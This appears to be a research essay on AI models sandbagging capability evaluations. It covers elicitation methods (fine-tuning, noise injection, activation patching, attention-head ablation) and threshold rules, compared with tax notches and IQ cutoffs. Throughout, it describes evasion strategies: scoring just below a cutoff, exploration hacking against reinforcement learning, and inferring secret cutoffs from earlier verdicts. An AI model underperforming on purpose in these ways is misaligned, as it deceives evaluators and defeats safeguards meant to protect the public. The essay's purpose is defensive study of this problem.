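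In the running example, an honest model that scores 49 could reach 59 after such training and cross the threshold. Whether that should count depends on the threshold's purpose. If people who want to misuse the model could train it the same way, they could get the extra ability too, so it doesn't matter whether the model was hiding it. If the training example supplied the answers, as in tic-tac-toe, the new score is weak evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

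Later results suggest that a few correct examples aren't always enough. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on models that other researchers had trained to hide their ability. Full fine-tuning brought a password-locked model from the Mistral family to an average of 28%, while putting five correct examples in its prompt brought it to 58%. For a version with a more robust lock, fine-tuning reached 58% and the five examples 27%. Niyigaba and colleagues chose their training settings on separate questions, whereas the blue team in the auditing game selected the training stage that did best on the test itself. That may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but the models and training procedures also differed.

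Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to sandbag on a general-knowledge exam, full fine-tuning brought its score back up to an average of 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in four would end up below 50%. An evaluator who trained the model only once could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

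Evaluators could try several methods of eliciting hidden ability and keep the highest score, since a sandbagging model can't show ability it lacks. Near the threshold, though, keeping the highest score makes luck matter more. An honest model with a 49% chance of passing each task will cross the threshold about 95% of the time if evaluators take the best of five runs, compared with about 46% for a single run.

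### Random noise

Another way to recover hidden ability is to add noise, or small random changes, to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise would rarely improve a model that was not deliberately underperforming, but in one that was, it might disrupt the mechanism for underperforming before it damaged the ability itself.

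The researchers increased the noise step by step and divided each model's best score by its original score. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. The method also worked on Mistral Large in a version of the 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues, where nobody had told the model to underperform.

These ratios are less useful near a threshold. The largest came from a model that started with a very low score. A model that scores 49 but could score 70 would have a ratio of at most 1.43, even if noise restored all of its hidden ability. If it could score only 56, the ratio would be at most 1.14, which is no higher than the largest ratio for an honest model. The test therefore couldn't distinguish that model from an honest one, although any score of 50 or more would still change the verdict.

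Later studies found smaller effects. Taylor and colleagues measured average ratios of about 1.09 on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, noise left both password-locked models at about 16%. Noise may work better against underperformance caused by a prompt than against underperformance trained into the weights.

### Targeted changes inside the model

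More targeted changes have recovered much more hidden ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model processes each question in a series of layers, which all read from and add to a shared internal record. The study found that early layers add a signal to sandbag, and that a later layer reads this signal and determines the answer.

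Erasing the signal works only if the model has finished writing it and hasn't yet used it to choose an answer. If researchers erase it too early, another layer may write it again.

Replacing the signal with its honest value at one layer recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores. At 96% recovery, a model that scores 49 when sandbagging and 70 when honest would score about 69. The method doesn't retrain the model, so the gain can't come from new knowledge.

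To find the signal, however, Tan and colleagues needed 40 questions that the same model had answered both honestly and while sandbagging. An evaluator who doesn't know what makes the model honest may be unable to get these examples. The single-layer method also failed against a more robust lock that spread the change across many layers. A second method restored full ability even against this lock, by replaying the internal traces left by a password. It didn't depend much on the exact password, but they tested it only on models that had one.

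Niyigaba and colleagues developed a method that partly avoids the need for honest examples. They studied attention heads, the components that control how a model combines information from different parts of a text. When a model sandbagged, some heads became less closely coordinated with their usual groups. Switching off the most affected heads raised one Mistral model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads didn't help. In the main tests, the same procedure lowered honest models' scores by at most 1.25 points.

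For password-locked models, the researchers approximated honest behaviour by starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to the correct answer. They then used a few correct examples to train small adjustments to the selected heads. This brought both password-locked models to about 52%, although putting five correct examples in the prompt, with no training, did about as well.

### Tasks without a known answer

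The training method that worked best in the auditing game needed a correct solution to a task from the same test. Evaluators can easily supply one for an exam, but a correct solution may not exist for tasks that test the most dangerous abilities. For OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, evaluators would need a person or another model that could already plan and run a new attack on a hardened target.

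Evaluators who don't have a correct solution could train the model on a different task and hope that it stops sandbagging on all tasks. This worked on Cedar, which was sandbagging broadly. Training it on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. It didn't work on Oak, where training on a reasoning task raised the reasoning score by 7 points but left the hacking score unchanged. A model that sandbags to avoid a restriction on dangerous abilities has a reason to behave like Oak, since it gains nothing by doing badly on harmless tests. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't recover their hidden ability.

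Evaluators who can't produce a solution but can recognise one could use reinforcement learning to try to recover hidden ability. They can often check whether a cyberattack worked, but a reliable check in biology may require a slow laboratory trial like Anthropic's.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because it strengthens only good answers that the model already gives some of the time. A model could keep the training from working by failing consistently enough, which Taylor and colleagues call exploration hacking. If a model gives a good answer only once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem, it will succeed on fewer than 1% of problems, leaving the training little to strengthen.

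The gpt-oss-120b study mentioned earlier looked at what evaluators can do when their supervision is weak. Tan and colleagues summarise its method as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. Even a flawed demonstration could get the model to make real attempts, which reinforcement learning could then improve.

A model might also perform well whenever it seems to be in training and return to sandbagging afterwards. Taylor and colleagues suggest that easily checked answers could be one clue that it is in training. This strategy would only partly hide that a model has passed a threshold, because evaluators could see its ability during training. If it completes 70 tasks then, they know it can do them, even if it later completes only 49. The strategy is more dangerous for open-ended work, such as research, where the model could continue to underperform because the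 quality of its answers is hard to check.

Haroen and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown ability by testing whether the model would sandbag on harmless questions that it normally answered correctly. This approach could show evaluators that a model is likely to sandbag on real tests, but not how far its scores on those tests fall below its true ability.

A failed attempt at recovery doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability either. Taylor and colleagues didn't allow honest models in the auditing game to lose more than five points during preparation, because they had no reliable way to show that a model had lost an ability and wasn't hiding it. An evaluator who has tried every available method and still sees 49 passes has the same problem.

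## Whether decision rules can remove the gain from landing just below a threshold

Even if evaluators can't recover the ability a model is hiding, developers may be able to remove the gain from hiding it. In the payoff example, a model gains 1 for each point it shows and loses 20 if its developer restricts it. It stops at 49 because a score of 50 triggers the entire loss. A different rule could spread the loss over many points, or withhold from the model the score at which the loss begins.

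### What the companies' policies ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) describes its capability thresholds in words. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A developer with such a model should make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

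The policy is less demanding when a model may not have reached the threshold. The 2024 version required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which would have been hard to make for a model just below one. The current version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to discuss in it whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic also presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Its commitment to delay development until it has such an argument applies only in limited circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

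Anthropic doesn't use the word "sandbagging" in the policy, but warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company wants developers to consider whether those systems have corrupted the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses sandbagging by name. In it, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

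OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it was still developing threat models and tests for sandbagging. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

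Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels, and combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment of whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that addition but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

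All three companies therefore allow for judgment in close cases. This means a model can't look up the score it has to stay below, but it also leaves evaluators without a score that would decide the case.

### Close calls in 2026

OpenAI has twice treated a model as more dangerous than it could prove it was. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI classed the model as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

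In the second case, OpenAI said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, but by then OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and containment. On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

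These announcements give no sign that Astra held back on the cybersecurity tests. The verdict moved upwards over 25 days as evidence accumulated, as it would for a very capable model that OpenAI had only begun to test. The same sequence could occur if better elicitation revealed ability that a model had been hiding, so the timing alone can't rule out that Astra held back.

In its closest decisions, Anthropic, by contrast, has judged that the model was below the threshold. The company releases its most capable models in two versions, Fable for general use and Mythos for approved organisations, with looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

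Both judgments can be true because CB-2 requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, and significant help can fall short of that. But Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card. Its first threshold for advanced weapons development, added in 2025, applied to models that could substantially uplift the work of moderately resourced state programmes. Significant help is much closer to substantial uplift than to substitution for experts. The two definitions also cover different attackers, so the model wouldn't necessarily have met the older one. Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat of concern more closely, but a developer that rewrites a threshold can change a model's distance from it without changing the model.

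The verdict on Mythos 5 also made less difference than it could have. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both of its weapons thresholds, although it thought the model had crossed only the lower one.

Later models remained close to the threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again found, "with some uncertainty", that they did not meet CB-2. In a published outside review, MCNAIR found that this decision depended heavily on labor-intensive tests. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May.

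For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to use the model on difficult scientific planning tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who gives these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never says what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

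So these verdicts rest on experts' scores and on a judgment about what the scores mean. A model could in principle lower the scores by giving subtly bad advice. The Mythos 5.2 card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies with only shallow relevance, but the same failures appeared in earlier models, and ordinary limits on ability would explain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, though suspicion alone isn't evidence that either model sandbagged.

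### A threshold met without a score

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A model can meet it by replacing the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant AI help, automation plausibly accounts for much of the gain, and further acceleration seems likely.

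By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. But it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a model it had already released, so the report didn't depend on that judgment. To avoid the report, a model would have to underperform broadly enough that it didn't look clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and narrowly failing one test wouldn't be enough.

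*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-sale filing of 10 November in which Anthropic went further and said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model hasn't met the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain.

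Mowshowitz disputes the judgment about the model. He cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2. The estimate also concerned a stronger internal model. And doubling the speed of research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, as Anthropic's policy points out for researchers' productivity.

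A decision based on future models gives the current model no score to aim for. The current model could still have some influence on the decision, because models do part of the research that determines the rate of progress. A model that underperformed in that work, as Astra did on safety research, might slow the trend the company is measuring. It would have to underperform for months across thousands of tasks, which is much harder than failing a few questions in one test.

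### Spreading the cost over many points

A developer that does use scores could increase the burden gradually. Suppose it imposes no burden up to 50 points, and each further point adds safeguards that reduce the model's payoff by 0.8. A model that shows 60 loses 8 to the safeguards. It still gains a net 0.2 for each point it shows above 50, so it does best to show its true score.

This works whenever an extra point adds less burden than the model thinks the point is worth. If the model valued a point at only 0.7, each point above 50 would leave it 0.1 worse off, so it would stop at 50. The near misses would return, clustered at 50 instead of 49.

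The gradual rule also delays full protection. If full safeguards impose a burden of 20 on the model, the rule reaches that level only at 75 points. A model that scores 60 would face two fifths of the burden, even though the developer set the threshold at 50 because it thought models that capable needed full safeguards. The developer may be tempted to impose the remaining safeguards once it sees the score. If models expected this, they would treat the rule as a sharp cutoff and hide their ability again.

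A developer could avoid that temptation by starting the increase at 25, so that the full burden applies at 50. A model would still lose 0.8 per point, and no model with a true score of 50 or more would escape full safeguards by deliberately scoring below 50, unless it cared more about restriction than the developer had assumed. However, weaker models would face more restriction. If harmless models had true scores spread evenly from 0 to 49, nearly half would bear some burden, and their average burden would be about half of a full restriction.

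### Keeping the cutoff secret

A secret cutoff is another way to spread the penalty across scores. Suppose the developer draws the cutoff at random, with every value from 30 to 70 equally likely. Within that range, each extra point raises the chance of restriction by 2.5 percentage points, which lowers the model's expected payoff by 0.5. The point itself adds 1, so the model again does best by showing its true score.

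The model values each point at 1 and loses 20 if it is restricted. If the developer draws the threshold at random from 40 to 60, each point the model shows in that range raises the chance of restriction by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 1. That equals the value of the point, so the model does equally well hiding it or showing it. The range has to be wider than 20 points for showing it to be better. If the model lost 50 from restriction, even a range from 30 to 70 would be too narrow, and models with true scores from 31 to 79 would do best to show 30.

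The table compares these rules, along with a published cutoff of 40, for a model with a true score of 55.

| Rule | Average payoff for showing 49 | Average payoff for showing 55 | Best score to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cutoff at 50 | 49 | 35 | 49 |
| Published cutoff at 40 | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| Burden of 0.8 per point above 50 | 49 | 51 | 55 |
| Secret cutoff between 30 and 70 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 55 |
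| Secret cutoff between 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 | Anything from 40 to 55 |

A secret cutoff has a serious drawback, because the developer will sometimes draw the wrong one. With the range from 30 to 70, a model that scores 60 without sandbagging escapes restriction a quarter of the time. Across true scores from 50 to 68, where models could gain by sandbagging under a published cutoff of 50, an average of 27.5% would escape. If only 5% of models were willing to sandbag, the published cutoff would miss only that 5%. More dangerous models would therefore escape under the secret cutoff than through the sandbagging it was meant to prevent. Drawing from 10 to 50 would avoid this, but would restrict many harmless models.

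Keeping the cutoff secret also becomes less effective if the developer reuses it. Suppose the developer publicly leaves one model unrestricted at 45 points and another at 52. Later models can infer that the cutoff lies between 52 and 70. That range is only 18 points wide, so a model with a true score of 65 would now do better to show 52. The developer would have to draw a new cutoff for each model and keep to it even when a model with a plainly dangerous score fell below it.

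Vaguely worded thresholds keep a model uncertain about the cutoff without a lottery. But a developer that hasn't fixed a number in advance can move the threshold after seeing the results, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the threshold or the evidence had changed.

### Known margins

Developers could also restrict models that score somewhat below the danger level. If the margin is known, however, a model can still avoid restriction by scoring just below the new cutoff. For example, if developers restrict any model that scores 40 or more, a model can avoid restriction by scoring 39.

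A large enough margin can still protect people. With a published cutoff of 30, a model would hide ability only if its true score was between 30 and 48. A model with a true score of 50 would show everything, because its payoff would be 30 for doing so and 29 for hiding. Some models would still score just below the cutoff on purpose, but only models below the danger level. As with the other rules, the necessary margin depends on how much a model loses when it is restricted, which developers don't know for real models.

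Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured by how far a model had been scaled up. In 2024 the company replaced this with more general requirements because the science of evaluation couldn't support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. It also reported that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer.

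### Models that gain nothing from showing ability

None of these rules works on a model that places no value on showing its ability. A gradual burden gives it a reason to score at or below the point where the burden begins, and a secret cutoff gives it a reason to score below the whole range of possible cutoffs. With a secret cutoff, the model might therefore score 20 instead of the 49 it would have scored with a published one, which would make it look safer.

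Checking for hidden ability could deter such a model if being caught carried an extra penalty. With a published cutoff of 50, a model that does value points and has a true score of 50 gains 19 by hiding one task. If being caught led only to the ordinary restriction, evaluators would have to uncover the hidden ability at least 95% of the time to remove that gain. If the total penalty for being caught were 40, a success rate of 47.5% would be enough. A success rate below 100% could deter a model that doesn't value points only if being caught were worse for it than the ordinary restriction. Honest models would also be penalized whenever elicitation taught them something new, as it did for some models in the auditing game.

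The remaining option is to base safeguards on something other than the dangerous-capability score. OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity is a partial example, because a model could then look weak only by also predicting text badly. But perplexity is a less accurate measure of dangerous capability, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do in biology or hacking.

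### What clustering shows about people

Economists have studied the same incentive in tax systems. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem examined Pakistani tax records. At certain incomes, the tax rate on a person's whole income jumped, so someone who earned slightly more could keep less. Taxpayers clustered sharply just below these points.

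Most taxpayers just above the thresholds, however, had not lowered their incomes, although doing so would have left them better off. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to frictions, such as difficulty adjusting income or not knowing the rule. A cluster just below a threshold therefore includes only the people who were both willing and able to move. Models that try to score just below a threshold but have poor control over their scores could likewise produce only a small cluster.

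McCrary turned this pattern into a statistical test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008). The test counts the cases in each narrow range of scores, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. If nobody can control their exact score, the curves should reach the cutoff at about the same height. McCrary found no significant gap for close elections to the US House of Representatives. He did find one for votes on bills in the House, where far more bills passed narrowly than failed narrowly, as one would expect if party leaders count votes in advance.

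AI evaluation has too few models to reveal sandbagging through a cluster of scores just below the threshold. In the earlier population of 10,100 models, 195 scored 49 and 95 scored 50, a difference that would be easy to see. With 20 models drawn from the same population, the expected number at 49 would be about 0.4, compared with 0.2 if none were sandbagging. Evaluators would need roughly 1,000 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess at 49, if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. Random variation between runs would blur the cluster, so they would need even more. Successive versions of one model don't count as independent cases, because they may share the same tendencies.

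Evaluators can repeat a test on the same model with a different cutoff, which tax authorities can't easily do with a taxpayer. If copies of a model were told that the threshold was 40, 50 or 60 and scored 39, 49 and 59 respectively, evaluators could detect the manipulation without data from other models. This would work only if the model believed what it was told, and Kimi's frequent doubts about its note suggest that many models wouldn't. The method would also miss a model that aimed for a plausible score unrelated to the cutoff.

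### The IQ cutoff in capital cases

American death penalty cases offer a closer parallel, because some defendants benefit from a low score on a test of ability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities. Florida then refused to hear further evidence of disability from anyone with an IQ score above 70. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court rejected this rule because it ignored measurement error. Someone who scores 71 probably has a true score between 66 and 76. Courts must let defendants whose scores fall within the margin of error present other evidence, such as lifelong difficulties with everyday tasks.

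The Court gave defendants who score just above 70 a wider inquiry rather than a new cutoff, and a defendant can't win that inquiry by controlling a test score alone. The margin still favours the defendant, because one who deliberately underperforms no longer has to score as low as 70. That is reasonable where the worse mistake is to execute someone who should have been spared. In AI evaluation, the worse mistake is usually to release a dangerous model, so a margin should extend below the threshold and count against models that score within it.

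Repeated testing hasn't settled these cases either. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five IQ scores between 72 and 78. The Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should weigh several scores, but in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) it dismissed the case without deciding. The question remains open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*. The dismissal left in place a lower court's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled, which was based on more than his scores.

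KPLC's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor thought the case gave the Court no basis for guidance on how to handle multiple IQ scores, and that she noted experts disagree about the right method. Justice Thomas, dissenting, wrote that Smith had tried to convince courts he was not intelligent enough to be executed. If a person has the same reason to do badly on every test, averaging the scores reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for deliberate underperformance. The same is true of repeated runs of a sandbagging model. Courts can look at school records and other evidence from before the crime. Evaluators of a new model have much less history to consult, although its behaviour on ordinary work may help.

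### The cost of caution

Every rule that protects against a near miss also burdens some harmless models or harmless uses. Anthropic's filters on Fable, which block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, are a recent example. In August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Many of the earlier blocks may therefore have added little safety, though this inference relies on the judgment of Anthropic, which benefits from removing them.

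Filters also make it practical to increase restrictions gradually, because Anthropic can tighten or loosen them by subject without withdrawing the whole model. If Fable blocks a request in either field, another Claude model answers it, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Such a restriction disrupts users' work less than a ban, and it may also reduce a model's incentive to hide its ability.

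Delay is harder to divide into small steps. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay didn't depend on a test result, so no model could have avoided it by scoring lower. But a developer can't delay that long many times without falling behind competitors that don't wait.

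This pressure has already changed one policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite made such delays depend largely on competitors. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument has merit, but it is strongest when a threshold is close and a pause would be expensive, which is also when the rule is supposed to matter.

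A rule that restricts models often gives a developer more chances to argue for raising the cutoff. If the developer restricted every model that showed 30 or more, and true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 70% of models would face restriction if they showed their true scores. More than a quarter of those would be harmless, and each harmless case would give the developer both an honest and a commercial reason to raise the cutoff. Amodei has proposed letting regulators block the release, and even the training or internal use, of models whose risks they consider unacceptable. A regulator wouldn't lose sales by restricting a model, but it would face the same uncertainty about a score of 49.
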